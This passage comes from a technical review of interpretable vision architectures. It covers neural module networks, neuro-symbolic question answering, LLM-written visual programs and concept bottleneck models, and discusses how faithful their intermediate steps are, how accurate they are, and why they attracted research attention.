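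Mascharka and colleagues measured how often the centre of a marked region fell on a correct object. The final TbD-net had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.99, so it marked very few wrong regions and missed very few correct objects. These figures cover only the modules that select objects by a property.

CLEVR's standard test images resemble its training images, but a variant of the dataset changes the colours between the two. In training, cubes are always grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are always red, green, purple or cyan. The test swaps the two sets of colours. TbD-net's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4% after the swap. It identified shapes correctly 90% of the time in familiar colours and 22% of the time in new ones, while its recognition of colours fell only from 91% to 84%. In one image, the "cube" module missed a cyan cube and partly marked a brown cylinder. The module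 had learned colour as part of what makes a cube, which test images with the training colours would not have revealed. Further training on 30,000 questions with the new colours brought accuracy above 96% on both sets.

A map can also look clear without helping people judge whether the answer is right. In the Stack-NMN study, people rated from 1 to 4 how well they understood the steps. They then looked at steps with the final answer hidden and guessed whether the system had answered correctly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

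| System | Clarity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, with program labels | 3.47 | 54.5% |
| Stack-NMN, without | 3.33 | 62.5% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% |

Each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points, so the version with the clearest steps was no better than chance for spotting failures, and the other version's lead over MAC could be random variation. Hu and colleagues suspect that program labels taught the system to produce layouts that look intuitive but don't reflect how it solves the problem.

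### Measuring each step

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do what their names describe. They used NLVR2, in which a system must decide whether a sentence about two photographs is true. For "all the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and checks that the numbers are equal. The network can answer correctly even when its "find[dogs]" module misses a dog, because it has merged finding dogs with selecting black ones.

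Experts drew the correct output of every step for 536 examples. Subramanian and colleagues gave the network the correct programs, so any mistake came from the modules. They scored each step by F1, which combines precision and recall. A step that selects one of two dogs and nothing else has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. The modules choose among boxes proposed by an object detector, which limits the best possible score to 0.89.

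| Version | Accuracy (%) | F1 of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7 | – |
| Modules, counting with image features | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Modules, counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Modules, counting that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with other words hidden | 67.3 | 0.33 |
| The same, with pretrained steps | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| Both changes | 68.7 | 0.47 |

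The network was nearly as accurate as LXMERT, but its intermediate steps were mostly wrong. The main cause was the "count" module, which received image features and could therefore do the jobs of "find" and "filter" itself. Restricting it to the probabilities from the previous step more than doubled the score for the steps. However, a module that simply adds up these probabilities counts 20 boxes at 5% each as one object. The third version of the module avoids this error with fewer than 300 weights.

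LXMERT computes each word's vector from the whole sentence, so the vector for "llamas" can also carry information about "eating". In one example, "find[llamas]" marked none of the llamas, presumably because none of them was eating. The remedy is to hide the other words and compute the vector from the relevant word alone. For pretraining, Subramanian and colleagues labelled the correct boxes for "find" and "filter" using GQA, a dataset of compositional questions about real images (*Trends in Integration of Vision and Language Research*, 2019).

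Together, the changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 points compared with the first module version. The resulting F1 of 0.47 is only about half the ceiling. The average was 0.71 for "find[dogs]" but only 0.05 for "find[safety pin]", so a reader can trust the steps for common objects much more than for rare ones.

On NLVR2, more faithful steps did not help the network handle new kinds of program, and the least faithful version tended to do best. In a test on text, however, labels for the steps raised performance on new operations from 32.3 to 78.3 F1.

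### New combinations of familiar things

A module for "left of" should work for any two objects, including pairs that never appeared together in training. Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues tested this in *Systematic Generalization* (2018), using images of five scattered letters and digits and questions such as "is there an A left of a B?". In the hardest version, each first object appears with only one second object during training, so training covers 144 of the 5,040 possible questions and the test uses the other 4,896.

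One study compared two layouts of three modules for answering whether objects A and B stand in a given relation. In a tree, one module processes the image for A and another for B, and the third receives both results and checks the relation. In a chain, the output of the module for A goes into the module for B, whose output goes into the module for the relation.

The tree answered almost every new question correctly, while the chain did barely better than chance. The chain succeeded when trained on all pairs, so it could represent the task. Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that the tree's third module can learn about positions regardless of which objects occupy them. FiLM's error rate was 34.7%. MAC's averaged 13.7% but varied widely, and three of 15 training runs succeeded almost completely.

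The right layout is hard to learn from answers alone. On the hardest version, a network trained to choose between the chain and the tree kept using the chain when the tree's initial probability was 10%, and its error rate was 32% or 48% depending on the type of module. When the tree's initial probability was 90%, the error rate was below 0.5%. Real questions allow far more than two layouts, so the initial probability of a suitable one would probably be below 10%.

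These results support building the structure of a question into a network, but they don't show that readable steps help. The tree of modules generalised even though it passed blocks of unnamed features from one module to the next.

### From rendered scenes to photographs

On VQA, the gains were much smaller than on CLEVR. N2NMN reached 64.9%, compared with 64.7% for the winner of the 2016 challenge, which used the same image features but no modules. Stack-NMN reached 66.0% when trained with layouts from a parser and 65.5% without them. On the second version of VQA, whose answers are harder to guess from the question alone, the layouts made almost no difference (64.0% with them and 64.1% without).

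Questions about photographs tend to be short. The largest layout that Andreas and colleagues needed for VQA had four modules, and the Stack-NMN paper notes that these questions test recognition more than reasoning. There are also no correct programs to learn from, only parses of the questions. Andreas and colleagues checked 50 parses and found that most of those for simple questions were correct, but those for complicated questions often included irrelevant words.

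Short questions don't fully explain why modules failed to improve accuracy, because modules didn't help on NLVR2 either, and some of its sentences need several steps. Recognising the objects is probably the greater difficulty. The original system needed only eight modules for SHAPES, one for each colour, shape or relation, but 1,995 for VQA. CLEVR is also simple, with only three shapes, good lighting and little ambiguity, so a "cube" module gets thousands of clean examples, which a "safety pin" module will not get.

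In later systems, the modules are not trained together. Some run the program on a symbolic table of the objects in the scene. In *ViperGPT* (2023), a language model writes a Python program that calls separately pretrained vision models, and the paper claims that this guarantees faithfulness by construction. This is true of the logical steps, since a Python comparison of two numbers only compares them. The vision models are at least trained for the job their name describes, but a detector can still learn the wrong cue for an object, as TbD-net's "cube" module did.

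## Symbolic scene descriptions and executable programs

Module networks access the image features at many steps, so a step can use information that isn't in the map it receives. NS-VQA, the system Yi, Wu and colleagues described in *Neural-Symbolic VQA* (2018), prevents this by using the image only to fill in a table of objects with named properties. An ordinary computer program then answers the question from the table alone.

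### From image to table to answer

1. The scene parser finds objects with Mask R-CNN, a detector that outlines each one, and drops any with a confidence below 0.9. It predicts each object's shape, size, colour and material, and a second network estimates its position in space.
2. The question parser, which consists of LSTMs, translates the question into a list of steps.
3. The executor runs the steps. Each step is a short Python function with no learned weights.

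In one example from the paper, the question is about the material of the grey ball that is the same size as the cylinder. The scene parser produces this table, along with coordinates for each object.

| Object | Size | Shape | Material | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large | Sphere | Rubber | Grey |
| 2 | Small | Cube | Metal | Grey |
| 3 | Large | Cylinder | Rubber | Grey |
| 4 | Large | Sphere | Metal | Red |
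| 5 | Small | Sphere | Metal | Red |
| 6 | Small | Cube | Rubber | Yellow |

The question parser writes the program in the left column below, and the executor produces the results on the right.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| List all objects | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Keep cylinders | 3 |
| Take the only one | 3 |
| Find others of the same size | 1, 4 |
| Keep grey ones | 1 |
| Keep spheres | 1 |
| Take the only one | 1 |
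| Read off the material | Rubber |

If the scene parser had listed object 1 as small, the search for objects of the same size would have returned only object 4, and the grey filter would have left nothing. A person could compare the table with the image, change "small" to "large" and rerun the program to get "rubber". If the question parser had written "cube" instead of "cylinder", the table would be right and the mistake would be visible in the program. The executor applies the steps exactly, but when two steps are incompatible, NS-VQA picks an answer at random.

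### Few program labels, many object labels

NS-VQA reached 99.8% accuracy on CLEVR with 270 labelled programs, three for each of the 90 question families. TbD-net had reached 99.1% with 700,000 labelled programs. NS-VQA's question parser was trained first on the 270 programs, then by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, with a reward for each program that gave the right answer. Accuracy fell to 89.5% with two programs per family and 74.4% with one.

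Unlike a fixed executor, learned modules can compensate for a wrong program. With 9,000 labelled programs, Johnson and colleagues' system of generic modules recovered the correct program for only about half of the questions. NS-VQA recovered it for 88% with 500 labelled programs. NS-VQA still sometimes got the right answer from a wrong program, but in the example Yi and colleagues show, the program only adds redundant steps.

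NS-VQA used few program labels, but it still needed detailed supervision for its scene parser, which learned from 4,000 generated images in which every object had an outline and a label for every property. Software that draws the scenes can easily supply these annotations, but they are much harder to get for photographs.

The separate stages and named table made it easy for Yi and colleagues to locate and repair a large failure. On the version of CLEVR that swaps the colours of cubes and cylinders, their model's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%, lower than TbD-net's 75.4%. They traced the drop to the scene parser, which had learned to recognise shapes by their colour. A separate shape network that received only grey images raised accuracy to 98.4% without any training on the swapped colours.

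### Learning properties from answers

Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, trained their system, NS-CL, without property or program labels. It learns what "red" and "cube" look like from questions and answers about images. It still needs a detector trained on 4,000 images with boxes around the objects, a hand-written list of concept words, and the fixed set of program steps.

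For each object o, NS-CL computes a list of features and turns it into one vector for shape, one for colour and so on. Each concept also has a learned vector. The probability that the object is a cube depends on how closely the two vectors point in the same direction:

p(cube) = σ((cos(shape(o), v_cube) − γ) / τ)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, γ is the similarity at which the probability is one half, and τ sets how sharply the probability changes around that point. With invented values of 0.2 for γ and 0.1 for τ, a similarity of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.95, and a similarity of 0.1 gives 0.27.

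An executor that only handles yes or no would give training no direct way to adjust these vectors. NS-CL therefore runs each program on probabilities. Filtering takes the smaller of two values, "exists" takes the largest value in the set, and counting adds the values up. For "how many red cubes are there?", with invented numbers:

| | Red | Cube | Red cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
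| Object B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Object C | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The count is 1.1. If the right answer is 2, training raises the value that limits each object, which is "cube" for A and C and "red" for B. This answer alone is not enough to determine whether B is red or C is a cube, but other questions about similar objects will provide evidence for one or the other.

At the start of training, the system has learned neither the concepts nor how to translate questions, so a wrong answer could come from either. Mao and colleagues use a curriculum to address this. The first lesson has short questions about the properties of single objects, the second adds relations such as "left of", and the third has the full range of questions. The scenes also grow from three objects to ten. When they removed the gradual increase in objects, accuracy on the concepts stayed at chance, and when they removed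 the gradual increase in question length, joint training did not converge.

NS-CL reached 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR with 5,000 images, less than a tenth of the training set. This matched MAC, which also needs no program labels. With only 10% of the images, however, MAC reached 67.3% and TbD-net 54.2%, probably because both, unlike NS-CL, have to learn from data how to count and compare.

### Does a concept learned from answers deserve its name?

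Mao and colleagues checked the concepts directly against CLEVR's true object properties, and about 99% were right. They also tested the models on simple questions such as "how many red objects are there?". Accuracy was 98.7% for NS-CL and 90.6% for Johnson and colleagues' generic modules.

A system can answer correctly even when its concepts don't match the true ones. If every training question asked whether a scene has as many cubes as cylinders, a system that had swapped the two names could still answer every question correctly. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) calls this kind of failure a reasoning shortcut, in which a system fits the training answers as well as possible using concepts that don't match the true ones. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, warn that such systems do poorly on new kinds of data and are harder to interpret.

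CLEVR largely rules out swapped names because many of its questions have "cube" or "red" as the answer. It has no questions that ask directly for the spatial relation between two objects, and NS-CL was less accurate on these relations than on properties. The names therefore seem most reliable where the questions test them one at a time.

A model can name objects correctly in familiar images while relying on the wrong cue. When NS-CL was trained entirely on scenes in which cubes and cylinders never share a colour, it too began to recognise shapes by colour. Mao and colleagues avoided this by pretraining and freezing the parts that compute the shape and colour vectors. Accuracy was then 98.9% on scenes with the two shapes' colours swapped, but this doesn't show that the model could have learned to separate shape from colour using only questions about the restricted scenes.

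NS-CL also bypasses the named concepts in some steps, such as when it decides whether two objects have the same colour. It compares their colour vectors directly, so correcting "red" to "blue" for one of them would not change the result.

### The neural state machine on photographs

Mao and colleagues also tried NS-CL on photographs, using programs from a grammar parser, and report accuracy comparable to MAC's. In one of their examples, NS-CL correctly answered a question about a cake even though it had located a dish instead, an error that was visible in the record of the steps but not in the final answer.

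Hudson and Manning (2019), in *Learning by Abstraction*, argue that fixed programs had limited earlier systems mostly to artificial scenes. Their neural state machine still builds a description of the scene but learns how to use it. A detector finds up to 50 objects in a photograph and outputs probabilities for each object's kind, colour, material and other attributes. Another network predicts relations between nearby objects, such as "holding". The vocabulary has 785 kinds of object, 303 attributes and 170 relations.

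Each concept has a vector, and the system represents a property as an average of these vectors, weighted by probability. If a shirt is 80% likely to be red and 20% likely to be orange, the system represents its colour as 0.8 times the "red" vector plus 0.2 times the "orange" vector. It turns the question into a series of instructions, also made largely from concept vectors. At each of eight steps, it moves its attention to objects or along relations that match the current instruction. For "what is the man next to the bus holding?", attention should move from the bus to the man and then to the object in his hand.

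A learned classifier chooses the answer from the properties of the last objects attended to and a summary of the question. The concept probabilities are a bottleneck, since all information from the image passes through them. But the classifier can also guess from the question, and its use of the concepts isn't readable the way NS-VQA's programs are.

On GQA, a set of compositional questions about photographs, the neural state machine reached 63.17% accuracy, compared with 60.34% for the next-best single model, 41.07% for a system given only the question, and 89.3% for people. When Hudson and Manning replaced the concept vectors with ordinary features, accuracy on a development set fell from 62.95% to 58.48%. Named concepts improved accuracy on photographs, as they did in Wu and colleagues' captioner.

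The neural state machine led MAC by about nine points on the ordinary test and by just as much on unfamiliar questions. After training without any questions about food or animals, it answered 40.24% of such questions correctly, compared with 31.12% for MAC. Its detector had learned to recognise food and animals in separate training, so the system could connect the new questions to concepts it already had. The paper doesn't report how often the scene descriptions were right.

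### What the table and the program leave out

A property without a column in the scene table can't affect the answer. Three shapes, two sizes, two materials and eight colours cover every object in CLEVR, but even the neural state machine's vocabulary omits most of what a photograph can show.

An object that the detector misses is also missing from every later step. In scenes from the video game Minecraft, most of NS-VQA's wrong answers involved objects largely hidden behind others. NS-CL scored 93.3% on these scenes, compared with 87.7% for NS-VQA, but it too missed a pig behind a tree. When Yi and colleagues tried their scene parser on real paper boxes and rolls, it sometimes listed shadows as objects.

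The program language also limits which questions a model can answer. Asking which animal is closest to the camera required adding an operation to CLEVR's language. On questions that people had written freely about CLEVR images, NS-VQA reached 67.8% with 500 program labels and 67.0% with 18,000, so the extra labels evidently didn't help. Some of the questions probably used words or required steps that the language doesn't have.

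### Language models that write the program

A large language model can write programs in a general language without training on labelled programs. In *Visual Programming*, Gupta and Kembhavi (2022) gave GPT-3 a few instructions with matching programs, and it then wrote programs for new instructions. Their system, VisProg, runs each program by calling ready-made vision models and image-processing tools, and shows the intermediate results as a visual explanation. *ViperGPT* applies the same idea with ordinary Python, and notes that earlier systems struggled because they had to learn programs and modules at the same time.

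This removes the fixed vocabulary and most of the limits on what a program can express, but it gives up the complete table. *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (2025) describes a VisProg program that checks whether a laptop or a chair is made of plastic. The program locates both objects, crops them from the image and uses a question-answering network to check whether each is plastic. This last step is an end-to-end network, so a reader can see its answers but not how it computes them.

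The vision models also make most of the errors. In a manual check of 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets, the same paper found very few faulty programs. Smaller language models working on less familiar tasks still write more faulty programs. In *GeoScope* (2026), which answers questions about very large remote-sensing images, a model with 8 billion parameters wrote 245 counting programs from the questions alone, and 74 of them had steps that didn't fit together.

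Newer systems also write their own tools. *Transductive Visual Programming* (2025) first solves problems with basic tools, then turns recurring parts of the solutions into new functions.

### Programs against a single vision-language model

Marsili and Gkioxari (2025), in *No Labels, No Problem*, report that their program-writing system, VALOR, answers spatial questions better than vision-language models that answer directly. In one example, GPT-5-Thinking compared the heights of a coffee table and a sofa in pixels without accounting for how far away each was. VALOR's program also used the estimated depth and got the right answer.

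The next table shows the effect of training each part. The language model learned from another model's evaluations of its programs, and the detector learned from boxes that a vision-language model had checked.

| Version | 3D questions (Omni3D-Bench) | GQA | Counting (CountBenchQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part trained for the task | 37.5 | 57.4 | 68.6 |
| Language model trained | 43.9 | 57.6 | 67.6 |
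| Language model and detector trained | 44.0 | 64.4 | 75.9 |

Better programs helped with three-dimensional questions, although training had included other questions from the same benchmark, without their answers. On GQA and counting, nearly all the gain came from better detection. VALOR also still relies on a vision-language model, GPT-5-mini, to identify the properties of objects.

Other results are less favourable to programs and named descriptions. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (2026) notes that several of the earlier best results on BLINK, a visual perception benchmark, came from methods without tools. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025), models inferred rules from images. When Qwen3-VL-30B received structured descriptions instead of the images, its average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0%, though this was a single run. Readable descriptions can evidently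 omit information that a model would have used.

The case for exact programs is stronger when the rule stays the same but the scenes get larger. In *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026) fine-tuned vision-language models on three simple tasks, such as adding handwritten numbers, and tested them on images with more objects than in training. The models did well on image sizes seen in training but failed on larger ones. ViperGPT's results were inconsistent across tasks. In the most reliable system, a vision-language model read the digits, shapes or colours and an exact logical program computed the answer, a structure close to that of NS-VQA.

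In these tests, however, people supplied the correct rule, so no model had to write the program. An exact program also does not correct reading errors. One task is to decide whether a row of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. A single misread digit reverses the answer, so wrong answers are more likely on longer rows.

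## What concept bottleneck models added and why the earlier designs drew less attention

Most of the systems described so far had a named layer designed for a single task: tissue labels for retinal scans, distances for driving, a table of objects for questions about simple scenes. In 2020, Koh and colleagues published a method for turning any end-to-end network into one with a named layer, provided the training images have concept labels. They also measured how the final answers improve as a person corrects the named values.

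### One layer and three ways to train it

The recipe changes two things. The designer resizes one of the network's layers so that it has exactly one output per concept, then adds an error term that compares each output with its label. Everything after this layer receives only these outputs, so the network is a bottleneck, y = f(g(x)). There are three ways to train its two parts:

1. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images, and f learns to predict the answer from the true concept labels. The two parts work together only after training.
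2. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including its mistakes.
3. In joint training, both learn at once from the loss L_task + λ · L_concept.

Suppose g outputs about 0.7 for "red wing" on most birds with red wings. An independently trained f may treat 0.7 as weak evidence, because it was trained only on inputs of 0 or 1. A sequentially trained f can learn that 0.7 from this g usually indicates a red wing. Joint training can also change the 0.7 if another value makes the species easier to recognise, and a smaller λ reduces the penalty for this change.

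### Accuracy on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the method on the bird dataset CUB, with 112 attributes as concepts, and on 36,369 knee x-rays. For the x-rays, the network predicted the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten findings such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space.

In the table, bird errors are the share of predictions that were wrong, and knee errors are root mean square errors. The knee findings were rescaled, so their errors are not in grade points.

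| Network | Species error | Bird concept error | Knee grade error | Knee concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.240 | 0.034 | 0.435 | 0.529 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.243 | 0.034 | 0.418 | 0.527 |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.199 | 0.031 | 0.418 | 0.543 |
| Standard network | 0.175 | – | 0.441 | – |
| Standard, without the narrow layer | 0.173 | – | 0.443 | – |
| Auxiliary supervision | 0.162 | – | 0.425 | – |

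Koh and colleagues describe the bottlenecks as comparable to the standard network, which is more accurate for the knee task than for the bird task. On birds, the joint bottleneck made 14% more mistakes than the standard network, and the sequential one made 39% more. These extra mistakes came from forcing the answer through the named attributes. The narrowness of the layer wasn't the cause, because the standard network has an equally narrow layer without names, and removing it changed almost nothing. The attribute labels did help the network recognise birds when used as auxiliary supervision, which gave the lowest error.

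On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and two of the three versions were clearly better than the standard network. The sequential version matched the standard network with only about a quarter of the data. Radiologists use these same findings to decide the grade, so the list leaves out little that matters. The labels may also make the findings look more predictive than they are. For people without clear arthritis in either knee at any visit, radiologists recorded only the joint space. The dataset used here sets their other findings to zero, so a zero can mean that nobody checked for the finding because the grade was low.

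Koh and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which the concepts are a linear function of the image and the answer is a linear function of the concepts, both with random noise. As the amount of training data grows, the avoidable error of an independent bottleneck, divided by that of a standard model, is at most

((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where k is the number of concepts, d is the number of input values, and σ_C² and σ_Y² are the noise in the concepts and in the answer. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values, and noise of 0.1 and 1, the bound is 0.11/1.1 = 0.10. If the concepts are as noisy as the answer, it rises to about 0.5. A few clean concepts should therefore help most when the answer is noisy. But this case assumes that the concepts contain everything the answer depends on, which an attribute list for 200 bird species may not.

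A bottleneck can also help when backgrounds are misleading. In another experiment, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training, such as a forest path, and onto a different kind for testing. The standard network's error was 0.627, and the bottlenecks' errors were between 0.482 and 0.496. Many species share an attribute like "black wing", so the training images showed it against many backgrounds, and the network was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

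### Bird attributes averaged by species

The very low concept errors for birds don't measure what the network detects in each photograph. Each photograph had labels from only one untrained online worker, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labelled "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least ten species had.

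A network can then get "black wings" right just by recognising a crow, as with the attribute tables for zero-shot recognition. The averaged labels are also wrong for some individuals. If most photographs of scarlet tanagers show red males, an olive-yellow female is labelled "red breast", and a network that correctly predicts her colour is marked wrong. The knee labels don't have this problem, because radiologists assessed each x-ray separately.

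### Correcting concepts one at a time

Koh and colleagues tested interventions by replacing predicted concepts with the dataset's labels and recomputing the answer, without a radiologist or birdwatcher taking part.

For the knee X-rays, "Concept Bottleneck Models" used separate validation images to rank the ten findings by how much correcting each one helped, then corrected them in that order. Correcting the first two lowered the grade error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent bottleneck was slightly worse than the others without corrections but best once all ten findings were corrected, because its second part had learned from the findings' true values.

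Two other results show that low errors don't guarantee useful corrections. When f was a single linear layer instead of a three-layer network, the errors before correction were similar, but corrections helped less. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. When they trained a joint bottleneck on the knee data with a λ of 0.01 instead of 1, replacing its predicted concepts with the true values slightly increased the grade error. Its outputs evidently no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

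Correcting a bird attribute takes an extra step because, in the sequential and joint versions, f receives raw scores, which have no fixed value for "present". Koh and colleagues set a corrected score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the attribute was present and to the 5th if it was absent. They also trained a joint version that passes on probabilities, which a person can set to 0 or 1. Corrections worked better in that version, but its species error before any correction was higher, at 0.224 instead of 0.199.

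Accuracy on birds improved substantially, but only after corrections to several groups of attributes, such as all the wing colours. If an attribute was visible in the photograph, Koh and colleagues corrected it to its label; otherwise, they set it to 0. They acknowledge that the results are still optimistic, because they assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species look alike. Since the labels were species averages, some corrections may have been wrong for the individual bird.

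They corrected the bird groups in random order, which wastes many corrections on attributes that were already right. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) tested better orders. On CUB, halving the error took 43 corrected attributes in random order but only 12 when starting with the attributes whose probabilities were closest to 0.5. The difference was smaller when correcting whole groups, which took 11 of 28 groups in random order and seven in the better order. Seven groups is still a lot for a birdwatcher to check, and they might recognise the species before finishing.

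Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* that concept bottleneck models typically used each correction once and then discarded it. Their version stores corrections for reuse.

### What was new in 2020

Koh and colleagues write that they "revisit the classic idea" of predicting concepts first. They cite the 2009 systems for faces and animals, as well as the later ones for retinal scans, question answering, image retrieval and street scenes.

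Changing intermediate values wasn't new either. Bucher and colleagues had edited answers in a generated dialogue, and Losch and colleagues had deleted the evidence for whole classes. Others had replaced all predicted values with human labels to estimate the best possible accuracy, as Chung and colleagues did for faces and Wu and colleagues for captions. These tests gave single examples, the effects of deletion, or accuracy with either none or all of the values replaced. Koh and colleagues measured accuracy with only some of the values replaced, on two tasks and for three training schemes. This showed that the most accurate bottleneck isn't always the easiest to correct, which matters if doctors are to use one.

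### How much attention the 2020 paper drew

In March 2026, the website Paper Digest ranked the paper by Koh and colleagues twelfth among the most influential papers of the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning, but this is weak evidence because the site uses its own ranking method. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, is better evidence. Of the papers it covers, two appeared in 2020, two in 2021, six in 2022, 11 in 2023, 33 in 2024 and about 50 in 2025.

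Neither source gives citation counts for the designs of 2014 to 2019, so the gap in attention can't be measured from them. The survey suggests that later researchers seldom treat those designs as forerunners. When it compares concept bottleneck models with other ways of building concepts into a network, it mentions attribute methods from 2009 and 2011 and then designs from 2018 and later that learn their own concepts or example images. It counts the 2021 article by Losch and colleagues as an early concept bottleneck model, though Schiele co-wrote both the survey and that article.

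Some earlier systems, such as Anderson and colleagues' system for captioning and question answering, were successful in their own fields. Named layers seem to have drawn less attention as a general way to explain and correct a network.

The most likely reason the earlier designs drew less attention is that most earlier researchers wanted named outputs for other purposes. Each of the other explanations fits only part of the period, and the effect on attention is an inference in every case.

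### A perceived accuracy penalty

Koh and colleagues say the early bottlenecks drew less attention because end-to-end networks overtook them in accuracy, which led to a perceived tradeoff between accuracy and readable concepts. They say bottlenecks remained more popular for tasks with few or no examples per class.

The accuracy results for the oldest systems support this explanation, since deep networks without named attributes soon far outperformed the 2009 face system. But Koh and colleagues cite no evidence of what other researchers believed, and by 2018 several results contradicted the general rule. Wu and colleagues' captioner did better with predicted words than with image features, and the retinal system had the same error rate as an end-to-end network. The explanation may still be right, because researchers may have kept the belief after the evidence changed. However, the 2020 bottlenecks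 also lost accuracy on birds and still attracted interest later.

### Names as a means to accuracy

Explanation often isn't among the stated aims of the earlier papers. Zhang and colleagues present PANDA as a method for inferring attributes from photographs of people in varied poses. The pedestrian detectors used attributes to reduce misses, and DeepDriving used distances to simplify control. Someone looking for a way to question a network's decisions had little reason to read these papers.

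The bird results from 2020 show why these researchers often chose other architectures. Auxiliary supervision was more accurate than any of the bottlenecks, so anyone who cared only about accuracy would have used the concept labels as extra training targets. But users can't correct such a network's answers by changing its concepts, and the ability to do that was the main attraction of the 2020 design.

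There were exceptions. Li et al. wanted to explain answers to questions about images, and both Bucher et al. and Losch et al. wanted to make a network's reasoning readable. But these papers came out in 2018 and 2019, so they had little time to become widely known before the 2020 paper appeared.

### Many terms and many venues

A researcher following this work would have needed several search terms. Bucher and colleagues presented their design as a "semantic bottleneck" at the 2018 Asian Conference on Computer Vision. Losch and colleagues wrote about "semantic bottleneck networks" in a 2019 preprint, and their conference paper appeared in 2020 at a German meeting on pattern recognition. The driving papers used the term "affordances", and Daniels and Metaxas used "scenarios". The retinal system appeared in a medical journal.

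There is no record of how much the papers' terms and venues affected the attention they received. Poor visibility can't be the whole explanation, since PANDA and Part-Stacked CNN appeared at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and NS-VQA at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Concept bottleneck models offered a common name and a recipe for any network, which probably mattered more than the venue. Koh and colleagues also released their code and a version of the bird experiments that others could run online, which made it easier to build on their work.

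### Explaining a network after training

Researchers who wanted explanations in terms of concepts could also leave the network's design alone. Network Dissection, a 2017 method by Bau and colleagues, checks how closely single units in a trained network match concepts that people have labelled. TCAV, a 2018 method by Kim and colleagues, looks for a direction v in the network's features h that separates images with a concept, such as stripes, from images without it. It then measures how the score of a class changes when the features move in that direction:

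sensitivity = v · ∂(class score)/∂h

If a small step towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra", the sensitivity is positive. The method needs example images for each concept, but the network doesn't have to be retrained and loses no accuracy.

This alternative was in active use by 2020, when Koh and colleagues cited a "flurry of recent papers" that applied it or similar methods to breast cancer, heart scans and storm prediction. They also tested its weak point by training linear probes to predict concepts from the features of their standard networks. On the knee data, the probes' average concept error was 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for the independent and sequential bottlenecks. On the bird data, the probes' error was 0.09, compared with 0.03 for the bottlenecks. A network that always answered "no" would get close to 0.09. The probes still learned something, since their F1 score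 was 0.77, but the bottlenecks reached 0.92. The bottlenecks could adapt their features to the concept labels, while the probes had to use features trained for another purpose.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change one concept inside the network without changing others, so probing can't replace correcting a concept. These methods may have drawn interest away from named layers after 2017, but they can't explain the limited interest in earlier years. They may also have prepared researchers for the 2020 paper, one of whose authors, Been Kim, had led the work on TCAV.

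### The cost of labels

The clearest practical drawback of these models is that they need concept labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledge this, and Knab and colleagues call complete labels a burden that takes extensive expert effort. The need for labels can't explain why the 2020 paper drew more attention than earlier ones, because it needed them too. But it may explain why so many papers followed a few years later, when researchers found ways to do without labels.

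A common approach uses two pretrained models. A language model lists visual properties that might distinguish the classes, such as "long curved beak". A vision-language model like CLIP then scores how well each phrase fits a photograph, and that score becomes the concept's value. The last layer, which maps concepts to classes, may be the only part that needs training.

Other methods find concepts in the images. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) learns a set of concepts for the task, which a person has to interpret afterwards, and represents each image only by which of them are present. In *DCBM*, Prasse, Knab and colleagues object that bottlenecks typically depend on language models or large image collections, which limits them when data are scarce. They define concepts as image regions found by a pretrained segmentation or detection model.

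If labels had been the main obstacle, most of the growth in papers should have come from methods that avoid labels. The next table counts the papers in the survey's list. The third column includes every paper in which a language or vision-language model chose the concepts, detected them, or both.

| Year | Papers listed | With such a model | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–2022 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
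| 2023 | 11 | 5 | 6 |
| 2024 | 33 | 16 | 17 |
| 2025 | 49 | 33 | 16 |

The counts only partly support the explanation. Automatic concepts account for all of the growth in 2025 but only half of it in 2024, when the number of papers without such models also nearly tripled. Many of those papers used ordinary human labels, so interest was growing even where labels cost as much as before. The survey also covers only the papers its authors selected, and researchers were adopting language models for many other purposes then.

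Knab and colleagues note that automatic concepts may simply replace the need for labels with the need for a suitable pretrained model. Without concept labels for at least some test images, nobody can calculate concept accuracy, so a user can't tell how often the value for "long curved beak" is right.

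## Whether a named channel carries only what its name says

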